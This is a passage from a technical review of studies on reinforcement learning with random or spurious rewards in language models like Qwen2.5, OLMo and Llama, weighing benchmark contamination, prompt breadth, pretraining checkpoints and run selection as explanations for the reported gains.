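A typical MATH-500 problem is written in words, so the model has to work out what the question means, choose a method and carry it out. Writing Python can help, even when nothing runs the code, because the model has to set out its method as definite steps. A RandomCalculation problem already gives the steps. Copying the expression into Python changes little, since the model must still produce the same digits one token at a time. So the code explanation would also lead us to expect little gain from random rewards on this arithmetic. It would help to know how often the model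 wrote code for these problems before and after training.

A better test would use problems that are new to the model but need skills it already has. *Mirage or Method?* comes close with the Operation puzzles from KOR-Bench, a benchmark whose puzzles depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest of any puzzle's text exactly, even when given the first 80%, but both model families often solved the puzzles within several attempts. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

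Format doesn't seem to explain all of Qwen's gain from random rewards, because they raised accuracy by 26.4 points, while a format reward raised it by only 10.0. With correct rewards, the model reached 82.4% accuracy. Random rewards did not help either model on harder material, such as KOR-Bench's cipher puzzles.

*Mirage or Method?* concludes that gains depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by pass@k, and that contamination isn't necessary. The results support the second claim more firmly than the first. The paper gives one score for each setting, and the score from a single run with random rewards can rise by luck, especially by as little as Llama's did. But recall of test problems is unlikely to explain a 26-point rise on puzzles the model shows no sign of having seen. Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems, and Chen and colleagues found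 them in a distilled Llama model.

### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the stored answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, starting with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token in the text a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

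During training with incorrect-label rewards, perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. Yan and colleagues call this the perplexity paradox. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high.

The rise isn't very paradoxical, because reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict the wording of problems, and Shao and colleagues used no KL penalty to preserve that ability. The fall is stronger evidence of recall. Yan and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer given only the problem, so the fall shows that training made the right answer more probable even without written working, as we would expect if the model were recalling it. However, an incorrect-label reward consistently favours some responses over others, so the result may not hold for coin-flip rewards.

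Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. The model has 28 layers, each containing a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which researchers often treat as a store of facts. Copying the trained model's internal activity into the original model one layer at a time recovered much of the improved accuracy up to layers 18–20, but far less from layer 21 onwards. They call layers 18–20 the anchor, which they believe triggers the recall of an answer. They call the later layers adapters, which adjust to pass the signal on. Llama, OLMo and the newer Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern, although Qwen3-8B also completes many MATH-500 problems from partial text.

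They tested these roles by resetting the MLP weights in selected layers of the trained model to their original values. The table gives accuracy on problems they classed as answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
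| Original | 78% | 50% |

Resetting the anchor removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so these layers contribute to the gain. But they don't produce it alone. When only layers 18–22 kept their trained weights, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, below the original model's 50%.

In another intervention, Yan and colleagues turned ten neurons in a layer up or down. At layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated sets by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8, with no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. But they had chosen the neurons partly because their output favoured the correct answer's tokens, so turning them up could help the model give that answer whether it had recalled it or worked it out.

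Finally, they built an audit that uses a classifier to read the activity at layer 19. The audit halves the activity of 50 neurons only if the classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. Of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had gained through training, the classifier flagged 79. The model then got 19 of the 128 wrong, so the audit directly ties only about 15% of the gain to this circuit. The classifier flagged nothing in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there could not change. This is evidence that the classifier can distinguish MATH-500 from newer problems, but not that the neurons matter only for recall.

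The main weakness is how Yan and colleagues identify leaked problems. They count a problem in a contaminated benchmark as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem would also meet this definition if the model solved it by switching from prose to Python rather than by recalling its answer. The original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 problems it had supposedly got wrong, presumably because the prompt or sampling had changed, so it could already solve many of them some of the time.

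The choice of MinervaMath makes this weakness more serious. Yan and colleagues treat the benchmark as contaminated and report that, after training, the model completed more of the benchmark's newly solved problems. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the untrained model completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each, almost as few as for LiveMathBench. If MinervaMath is mostly clean, the anchor layers also support gains that don't come from memorised test problems. Yan and colleagues' analysis is therefore better evidence about where training changed the model than about whether the change was in memory or skill.

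### Evidence that would separate recall from skill

In both explanations, the gain comes from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues themselves write in their revised abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The explanations differ in how far the gain should transfer. An amplified habit of setting out problems in code should help with new problems of the same kinds, while memorised answers help only with the problems they belong to.

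Counting Python can't settle the question. Most of the gain from random rewards came with a switch from prose to code, which seems to favour skill. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the solutions that Qwen produced from partial problems, they found coherent working and even valid Python that nothing had executed. The pretraining data may have included test problems with solutions in code, so writing more Python could itself be a way of recalling them. The two explanations make clearer predictions about other experiments:

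| Experiment on the trained model | Amplified skill predicts | Recall predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in MATH-500 problems | most of the gain remains | the gain shrinks, and the model sometimes gives the old answer |
| Write new word problems of the same kinds | a similar gain | little or no gain |
| Compare problems the original model can and can't complete from partial text, at equal difficulty | similar gains on both | most of the gain on those it can complete |

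The base-six example from Shao and colleagues provides a little evidence of the first kind. The untrained model got the original problem wrong and the version with a changed number right. A model reciting a stored answer should have done the reverse. But this is one problem, and the model had not yet trained on random rewards.

Contamination almost certainly inflates Qwen's scores on MATH-500, and recall probably explains some of the gain there. Recall is unlikely to explain all the gains from random rewards, because they also appear on the Operation puzzles and on newly generated problems.

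The arithmetic result has another possible explanation, because Wu and colleagues changed the training problems along with the test. Their MATH-500 runs followed Shao and colleagues in training on a varied collection of maths problems, whereas their arithmetic runs trained on 700 expressions of a single type. They could separate the two changes by testing the model trained on varied problems on RandomCalculation and the arithmetic-trained model on MATH-500. If the arithmetic-trained model also failed to improve on MATH-500, the narrow training prompts would be a likely cause, since the model could still recall MATH-500 answers.

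## Random rewards on narrow and broad sets of prompts

Training prompts can affect the outcome even when the reward carries no information, because they determine which responses the model samples and therefore which probabilities the random updates change. In August 2026, Clay and colleagues tested this by training with random rewards on a small set of maths problems and on a much larger, more varied set of prompts.

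They expected random reward to reinforce the likely answers, lower entropy and perhaps raise accuracy on a narrow set of problems that the model usually gets right. On a broad set, they expected it to encourage arbitrary behaviour of every kind, raise entropy and make the model lose what it had learned.

### One hundred problems or ten thousand prompts

Clay and colleagues drew each reward uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of flipping a coin. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was known to improve under random reward, and OLMo 3 (the successor to OLMo 2), which they assumed was free of such artificial gains.

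| Model | Narrow prompts | Broad prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 maths problems from DeepScaleR | 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations |
| OLMo 3 | 100 maths problems | 10,000 prompts, with equal shares of maths, instruction following and code |

With the narrow set, Qwen's maths scores rose much as they had in Shao and colleagues' experiments. With the chat prompts, its score on the MATH benchmark barely improved and its score on AMC problems fell.

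Entropy stayed low on the narrow set, but on the broad set it jumped at the first step and remained high. Random updates probably couldn't have had much effect that early. If Clay and colleagues measured entropy on the training responses, a more likely reason is that a chat message has many reasonable replies, so the model is less certain of its wording before any training.

Their measurements on OLMo 3 avoid this problem. Before training, they sampled one response to each of 200 prompts per subject, half from the training set and half held out. Every 50 steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to these responses and its entropy along them. They also ran three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). The table gives the results for the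 supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3.

| Measure | Broad prompts | Narrow prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | rose sharply at about step 400 | fell slightly |
| GSM8K | collapsed | fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400 |
| MMLU | collapsed | fell from about 65% to 62% |
| IFEval | collapsed | fell from about 79% to 77% |

In the broad run, the old responses became less probable and entropy rose by similar amounts in all three subjects, on both training and held-out prompts. MMLU scores also collapsed, although general knowledge was not one of the three subjects. Clay and colleagues call this global unlearning. In the narrow run, the damage was mostly limited to maths. The small fall on IFEval is better evidence of this than the MMLU score, because IFEval requires whole written responses, whereas MMLU only requires choosing among given options.

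Clay and colleagues repeated the broad run from three stages of OLMo 3's development: the base model, the supervised fine-tuned model, and a later version trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Entropy eventually rose in all three, but later with each stage. They had predicted this, reasoning that each stage lowers the model's initial entropy and so makes it more resilient.

The mathematics of random updates supports the prediction. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, random rewards produce an average squared gradient on the log-odds that is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0099 when one option has a probability of 99%, so the average squared gradient is about 25 times smaller in the second case, before the optimiser rescales the gradients. The evidence from the runs is modest, because three onset times in random order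 would match the predicted order one time in six.

### Does narrow training sharpen the model?

Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training makes the model's likely outputs even more likely. They think the effect depends on how accurate the model was to begin with, so it reinforced correct reasoning in Qwen but corrupted OLMo's maths. They argue that broad training effectively rewards any response to any prompt and so erases what the model has learned.

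OLMo's starting accuracy is hard to reconcile with this. It was right on 86% of GSM8K, so becoming more certain of its usual answers should have done little harm. Suppose that sharpening went all the way, and the model always gave whichever answer it had previously given most often. If the right answer was the majority answer on a fraction f of the problems, the starting accuracy could have been at most

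$$f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f).$$

For this to reach 86%, f must be at least 72%, so a fully sharpened model would still score at least 72%, far above 32%. The same limit applies if the model settles on a style of working it already used for at least half of its answers. Something other than sharpening must have caused most of the fall.

Entropy doesn't identify the damage either, because in the narrow run it fell slightly in all three subjects but only the maths score collapsed. Entropy measured on old responses may also miss a change in what the model now writes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that even with informative rewards, the relationship between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task.

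By chance, likely responses receive a disproportionate share of both rewards and penalties, so the two cancel on average. This is a further gap in the cause proposed by Clay and colleagues, who write only that likely responses are "disproportionately rewarded by chance". The explanation of erosion has a similar fault. A reward that favours all behaviour equally does not pull the model towards uniform probabilities, because the original policy already receives as much reward on average as a uniform one.

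So another mechanism must lower entropy on the narrow prompts and raise it on the broad ones. Clipping can lower entropy, but it should have had no effect here because Clay and colleagues trained OLMo fully on-policy, meaning the model learned only from responses by its current version. Curvature could explain the rise on broad prompts, since Chen and colleagues showed that unclipped random updates tend to raise entropy when a model already strongly prefers one option. But they also estimated that Qwen's entropy would rise on most maths problems, so curvature alone does not explain why entropy fell in the narrow run.

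Repetition might make random rewards affect narrow and broad sets of prompts differently. If each step used 64 prompts, as in Shao and colleagues' runs, 400 steps would visit each of the 100 problems 256 times, but each of the 10,000 prompts only two or three times. On a repeated problem, the model could drift until it gives the same answer nearly every time, most often one it already favoured, and then stay there. This would lower entropy, but there is no reason to expect average accuracy to rise, because the model would settle on wrong answers to some problems.

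Drift alone could also produce the opposite results in the two models. OLMo started at 86 out of 100 on GSM8K, so a random disturbance was more likely to lower its score than raise it. Qwen started well below what it could score with a different prompt, so it had much more room to improve.

### Separating breadth from repetition

The narrow and broad sets differ in subject, number of prompts and how often each prompt recurs. Clay and colleagues acknowledge the repetition but treat it as part of their explanation, writing that it is "exactly what drives the policy to collapse toward its prior".

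Qwen's gains can't depend on repeating prompts. Shao and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on 19,200 prompts from the full DeepScaleR set of tens of thousands of problems, so few if any problems recurred. Repetition also doesn't always do harm when the reward is informative. In early figures from Interconnects, the same model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training on a single example.

The broad sets also differ between the two models. Qwen's WildChat prompts replaced maths with general conversation, whereas OLMo's mixture still contained about 3,300 maths prompts, 33 times as many as its narrow set. The Qwen comparison is therefore mainly between maths and other subjects, while the OLMo comparison is between maths alone and maths with other subjects added.

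The most useful control would train OLMo on 10,000 maths problems for the same number of updates as the broad run, so that only the range of subjects differed. If general knowledge and instruction following survived, the breadth of the mixture would be responsible for their collapse in the broad run. If they collapsed anyway, the cause would more likely be the large number of rarely repeated prompts. A reverse control with 100 prompts spread over the three subjects would test whether frequent repetition limits the damage even when the subjects vary. Each condition would need many seeds, because runs that differ only in their random draws can end very differently.

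### Maths prompts with no maths in them

Mao and colleagues ran a related experiment that never repeated a prompt. They trained one OLMo 2 checkpoint with coin-flip rewards for 500 updates, each on four responses to a new prompt. They varied what the prompts contained and always tested the model on the same 200 newly generated maths problems.

Four of the five conditions used a template with instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Each filled the question slot with something different: an ordinary maths problem, a maths problem with its words shuffled, an unrelated question from MMLU or a string of random tokens. In the fifth condition, the whole prompt was random tokens. The model's starting score was about 20.5%. In the table, a gain means a final score more than ten points above the start, and a collapse means a final score of 5% or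 lower.

| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gains | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Shuffled maths problems | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| MMLU questions in the maths template | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the maths template | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

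Training on ordinary maths problems produced both large gains and collapses, even though every run used the same checkpoint, prompts and reward rule. A single run, such as OLMo 3's fall on GSM8K, is therefore weak evidence that narrow prompts harm that model in general. Results also depend on when a run is measured. One run on MMLU questions reached 86.0% at step 300 but ended at 22.5%, while another was at 18.5% at step 400 and ended at 86.5%.

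These results are also evidence against the simplest form of sharpening, in which training only makes a model more certain of its first choice at each position. Mao and colleagues tested the models by always taking the most probable next token, so this kind of sharpening would have left their answers unchanged. But accuracy changed by more than ten points in 21 of the 32 runs on ordinary maths problems, so the random updates must have changed which token was most probable at some positions.

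The subject of the questions mattered less than the template. With random tokens inside the template, the score moved up or down by an average of 12.6 points from its starting value. With random tokens alone, it moved by only 1.1 points, and the change was smaller in all 32 matched pairs of runs. The weights that Mao and colleagues trained still changed without the template, by one measure slightly more than with it, but in ways that barely affected maths performance.

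The comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction, because the strings without a template also excluded digits and words such as "solve". The evidence is much stronger for larger changes than for more frequent gains, since four gains in 32 runs compared with none could easily be chance. The template had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B: eight runs with random tokens inside it ended between 0% and 91.5%, while eight without it ended between 43% and 51%.

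This suggests a simpler explanation for much of what Clay and colleagues found. When prompts call for mathematical working, random updates affect the model's maths, and whether it gets better or worse depends in large part on chance. This fits the damage to OLMo 3's maths after narrow training and the small change in Qwen's MATH score after training on chat. It is less clear why the mixed prompts also destroyed OLMo 3's general knowledge. They may have disrupted abilities that all these tasks share, or the sudden collapse at about step 400 may have happened because training became unstable.

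Some of the lost accuracy could also come from a change in answer format. The best run in Mao and colleagues' table, at 86.5%, never used the answer marker specified in the prompt, so a strict grader would have given it zero. Reading a sample of OLMo 3's failed GSM8K responses would show whether it had lost the ability to solve the problems or had stopped giving answers in a form the grader could parse.

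Clay and colleagues seem too restrictive, at least about the choice of model, in concluding that spurious rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model already has a strong bias towards the subject. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, random reward raised a late OLMo 3 checkpoint's score by more than ten points in four of eight runs, the best of which went from 30% to 90%.

A broad set of prompts can protect a model from damage when the reward is informative. In the *Olmo 3* technical report (2025), training on instruction-following prompts alone raised IFEval scores but lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Training on a mixture of subjects kept both scores high, even though the model earned less reward in each subject than when it trained on that subject alone. The mixture included a reward for well-formed chat, so training could correct a decline in chat quality,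 which random reward on the same prompts would not do.

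## Random rewards applied at successive stages of pretraining

Random rewards raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a few other models, but Shao and colleagues found little benefit for most Llama and OLMo models. Researchers have proposed two simple ways to predict which models gain, based on how often a model is already right and whether it can find the right answer within several attempts. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, allow a cleaner comparison because they show how the same model responds to random rewards as its pretraining advances.

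### How much signal a coin flip removes

Chen and colleagues argue that more accurate models lose less when rewards are random. For a prompt with G rollouts, of which n_c are correct, they subtract the group's average reward from each reward and add up the results for the correct rollouts. The total measures the push towards right answers before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With ground-truth reward it is

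$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right).$$

The "damage", Δ, is this ideal total minus the total that the coin flips produce. Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

If 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, the expected damage is 4 and the variance is 1. If 12 are correct, they fall to 3 and 0.75. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve.

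The conclusion doesn't follow, because the ideal total also falls from 4 to 3. In both cases the expected damage equals the whole ideal signal, so the average push is zero. The stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain on that prompt.

The variance helps explain why accuracy fluctuated less in runs that started near 70% than in those that started near 50%. But the effect is small. Going from 8 correct rollouts of 16 to 12 reduces the standard deviation of the push only from 1 to 0.87. The formulas are also symmetrical, so a model that is right on 4 attempts should be just as steady as one that is right on 12.

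Chen and colleagues refine the argument by separating two mistakes, rewarding a wrong answer and failing to reward a right one. They correctly note that when most rollouts are correct, less of the damage comes from groups where the first mistake is more common. The first mistake outnumbers the second exactly when there are more heads than correct rollouts, which happens in 40% of groups with 8 correct rollouts and about 1% of groups with 12. But the average push towards right answers is zero however many heads there are, so the balance between the two mistakes gives stronger models no advantage.

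Their experiments are better evidence than the theory. With clipping on, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained about as much on MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little, but the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily early in training.

Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is stronger than the base version, yet it barely improved under any reward in Shao and colleagues' runs. They also found that random reward improved the 1.5B model, but only after more than 100 steps.

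The distilled Llama may have had MATH-500 answers to recall, which weakens its gain as evidence against contamination. Chen and colleagues report contamination on that benchmark in both the base Llama it was built from and the DeepSeek model it learned to imitate, although their appendix describes the Llama family as uncontaminated. The 1.5B model's failure suggests at most that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain.

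### Tasks the model can already do sometimes

*Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026) concludes that spurious rewards work only where a model's pass@k on the task is already high, a condition it calls strong model-task alignment. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after training with random or correct rewards. Counterfactual and Logic are parts of KOR-Bench, SynLogic is a set of generated logic puzzles, and BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

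| Model and task | Alignment | Before | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | weak | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
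| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Logic | weak | 28.8 | 23.6 | 34.4 |

Starting accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a model gains or loses. Qwen gained 13.6 points on a task where it started at 17.2% and lost 12.5 on one where it started at 45.2%. Pass@k is a better but imperfect predictor. Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic despite what the paper classes as weak alignment, and Llama gained almost nothing on Counterfactual despite strong alignment.

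Llama had little room to improve on Counterfactual, even with correct rewards. This suggests that the gap between pass@k and single-attempt accuracy may matter more than pass@k itself. A model with a large gap can often find the right answer given k attempts but is less reliable on a single attempt, so changing how it usually responds could raise its score a lot.

The comparison also varies many things at once. Qwen and Llama have different architectures and training data, and Llama had already learned to follow instructions. The tasks differ in format as well as difficulty.

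### One model at 37 points in its training

Mao and colleagues avoided most of these differences by following one model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so the architecture and number of parameters stayed the same. They used 37 public checkpoints, with 25 from pretraining, which covered 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from the 50 billion tokens of mid-training that followed.

Twelve reinforcement learning runs started from each checkpoint, four with correct rewards and eight with random rewards. The task was to solve short arithmetic word problems, such as working out a shopper's change, that a program had generated from templates. Each run made 500 updates, and for each update the model wrote four responses to one new problem. Training left the original weights frozen and changed only a small set of added weights. After training, the model answered 200 problems that it had not trained on.

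Mao and colleagues describe three stages. In the "dormant" stage, neither correct nor random rewards improve the model much. In the "receptive" stage, only correct rewards do. In the "autodidactic" (self-taught) stage, both do. The table gives accuracy at seven of the checkpoints, with gains in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Starting score | Mean gain, correct reward | Mean gain, random reward | Final scores, random reward |
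|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0–2% |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5% | +1.8 | −0.5 | 0–4.5% |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5% | +27.6 | −0.5 | 1.5–4% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 2–13% |
| Mid-training, 5 billion | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 2.5–77.5% |
| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 0–20% |
| Mid-training, 50 billion | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 0–23.5% |

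At the first two stages, 462 and 839 billion tokens, the model had the same score, 3.5%. Correct rewards raised it to at most 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and to as much as 55% from the later one, so the model had become much easier to teach before its starting score improved. Runs with random rewards did not show this difference, ending at an average of 3.0% from both checkpoints.

The third stage is less stable. Just after mid-training began, random reward added 26.8 points on average, but nearly all of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Eight billion tokens later, the mean change was −11.8 points. These are the highest and lowest means among the twelve mid-training checkpoints, only three of which gained more than ten points on average.

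The averages over all the checkpoints differ from the results at the three stages. With random rewards, the average score rose from 3.6% to 4.9% for the pretraining checkpoints, a gain of 1.3 points, and from 18.5% to 22.2% for the mid-training ones, a gain of 3.7. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 39 ended above their starting score and 56 below it.

The spread changed far more. No random-reward run from a pretraining checkpoint ended above 27.5%, whereas 15 of the 96 mid-training runs ended at 50% or higher. Mid-training made the model much more sensitive to random updates, and a minority of those updates happened to help a great deal.

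Large gains were also often lost. Of the mid-training runs, 35 scored at least 50% in one of the regular tests, but only 15 finished at or above that level. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues gave the model correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1% and 3%.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found that once a run reached high accuracy, it stayed there. The difference may come from the size of the random steps. Mao and colleagues computed each update from four responses instead of 128. Their learning rate was also 60 times as high, though they trained only a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher rate. Their runs are probably closer to a fast random walk, in which gains in accuracy are as temporary as losses.

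Clipping probably did not cause these gains. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no token crossed a clipping limit, yet five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four responses gained more than ten points.

### Other tasks and models

Mao and colleagues report a similar sequence on two other tasks, with different timing. In the lookup task, the model reads facts about invented people and works out, for example, where someone's teacher lives. Correct rewards raised accuracy from 3% to about 97% at 462 billion tokens, when arithmetic was still almost impossible to improve. In the programming task, neither correct nor random rewards helped much until mid-training.

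On the lookup task, the best random-reward run reached about 80% at three of the four mid-training checkpoints tested, but random reward lowered the average score at all four, by 37 points at the first and 7 at the last. Mao and colleagues define their stages by average gain, so by that definition the model never became autodidactic on this task.

OLMo 3 showed large gains from random reward only late in mid-training. The last checkpoint of SmolLM2, a smaller open model with 1.7 billion parameters, responded to correct rewards but not to random ones. The two runs with correct rewards reached 54% and 78%, while all eight with random rewards ended at 7.5% or lower.

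Supervised fine-tuning gave a roughly similar order. Training on complete worked solutions became effective earlier in pretraining than training on the same solutions with the numbers hidden. Fine-tuning uses no random rewards or group advantages, so this suggests that the timing depends partly on the model, not just the algorithm. The parallel is loose because hidden-number solutions still teach the model how to lay out an answer, and the two kinds of experiment did not use matched settings.

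The most obvious change at the start of OLMo 2's mid-training is the data, which includes many arithmetic word problems in the same style as the test. The test problems were newly generated, so the model could not have memorised them, but it had recently been trained on similar ones. The learning rate also changed at that point, so the checkpoints can't show which change made random rewards more powerful.

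### Identical responses, different learners

Random reward might help a more accurate checkpoint simply because that checkpoint writes better responses to train on. Mao and colleagues tested this by separating the model that writes the responses from the model that learns from them. They used the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one. Each wrote four responses to each of 500 problems, and both then trained on both sets of responses. They ran the experiment 16 times, each time giving the two learners the same responses and the same coin-flip rewards.

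The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the pretraining checkpoint from either set of responses. With the pretraining checkpoint's responses, the mean gains were 4.5 points for the mid-training checkpoint and 0.6 for the pretraining checkpoint. With the mid-training checkpoint's responses, they were 13.7 and 2.9. In one run, training on responses from a model that scored 2.5% raised the other model's score from 13.5% to 80%. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so it can't explain why one gained more.

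Most of these differences could still be due to chance. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training learner changed more than the pretraining learner when both used the pretraining checkpoint's responses, but not that it improved more often.

The experiment also revealed a problem with the scoring. The standard scorer looks first for a marked final answer and, if it finds no recognisable answer, takes the last number in the response. Some untrained models answer correctly and then make up another question, so the scorer may take a number from that question instead. Mao and colleagues therefore rescored the same responses using only the text before the next "Question:". Each final score in the table is the mean of 16 runs.

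| Responses written by | Learner | Standard score, before → after | Score up to the next question, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| End of pretraining | Start of mid-training | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Start of mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Start of mid-training | Start of mid-training | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

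With the second scorer, the pretraining checkpoint started out stronger than the mid-training checkpoint but got worse under random reward. The same rewards raised the mid-training checkpoint to 38–39%, slightly below the pretraining checkpoint's starting score. So the model could already do much of this arithmetic before mid-training, and random reward may have restored an ability that mid-training had made less visible.

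Answer format probably explains part of the result. Before random-reward training, 93.5% of the mid-training checkpoint's responses contained a marked answer, but afterwards only about half did. Perhaps mid-training had taught the model to give a marked answer after too little working, and random updates disrupted that habit. Comparing the working in its responses before and after random-reward training would test this guess. The guess would also fit the main experiment, where all 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50% when the scorer required the requested format, and eleven fell to zero.

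Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score also understated its ability, because the chat template lowered it. Such a model has more to gain from a random change in how it answers, but it may not improve. The last pretraining checkpoint's standard score of 2.5% understated its ability even more, and random rewards hardly raised it. If that checkpoint rarely stopped after answering, there would have been little useful behaviour for random updates to make more frequent.

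### What random reward leaves out, and what choosing a run puts back

Mao and colleagues propose random reward as a probe, a way to measure what a model can nearly do without teaching it the task. The usual kind of probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Because the classifier trains on the right answers, its success may reflect what it has learned and not what the model knew. Random reward avoids this problem, as they prove in a theorem. If each reward is independent of the prompt, the response and all earlier training, then

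$$I(R_t;\,C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0.$$

Here R_t is the reward at step t, C_t records whether the response was correct, H_t is the training history and X_t is the prompt. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reward therefore provides no information about whether the response was correct.

The theorem also covers the whole run. If no other training decision uses the answer key, replacing the key does not change the probability of any outcome. The proof follows their test of training twice with the same random draws but different keys. At every step the two models are still identical, so they receive the same update.

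Random rewards can't teach the model which answers are correct. But improvement under them doesn't show that the model could already do the whole task, because training can still use information in the prompts. In the random-token experiment, meaningless questions led to large changes in maths accuracy only when the maths instruction came with them. Llama-3.1-8B also made large gains only with the instruction. One of eight runs with it rose from 25.5% to 64%, while three ended at 5% or lower. Without it, no run gained more than ten points.

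Even with the instruction, the average final score was above the starting score only for Qwen2.5-7B, by 6.6 points. It was below the starting score for OLMo 2 and for Llama, which fell to 16.6%.

Information about which answers are correct can also enter the result after training, when a researcher chooses which run to report, because identifying the best run requires marking its answers against the key. The mid-training checkpoint at nine billion tokens scored 19% before the random-reward training, and its eight runs ended at 0, 0, 0, 12.5, 15.5, 20, 55 and 78%. The average gain was 3.6 points, but the best run gained 59.

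Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of N runs can add at most log₂N bits of information about the answer key, which is 3 bits for eight runs. This does not limit how much the score can improve, because a single bit is enough to choose between a run that scores 0% and one that scores 78%. The coin-flip rewards make the runs vary, and the researcher then selects among them, as an informative reward would normally do.

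Testing the chosen run on fresh problems would remove any luck in the original test. That luck is only a few points with 200 questions, so the 78% model is much better than the one it started from. But the procedure would still use correctness information, because marked answers decided which model to keep. Stopping a run at its peak, or drawing a curve that follows whichever seed is ahead at each step, also uses correctness information.

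Averaging over every run at an endpoint fixed in advance avoids this kind of selection, but the training settings may still depend on earlier graded results. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, so even their averages come from settings they chose partly using the answer key.

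## Noisy graders and problems a model cannot learn from

Few people deliberately train a model on coin flips, but some of the reward in ordinary training is also uninformative. The grader may mark some answers wrongly. Every rollout for a problem may earn the same reward, so GRPO makes no update. Or the rewards may be correct, yet the model never gets better at the problem.

### Random errors dilute the reward

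Suppose a grader flips each 0/1 reward with probability e, regardless of the response. A right answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − e, and a wrong answer earns 1 with probability e. The expected gap between them is

$$(1-e) - e = 1-2e.$$

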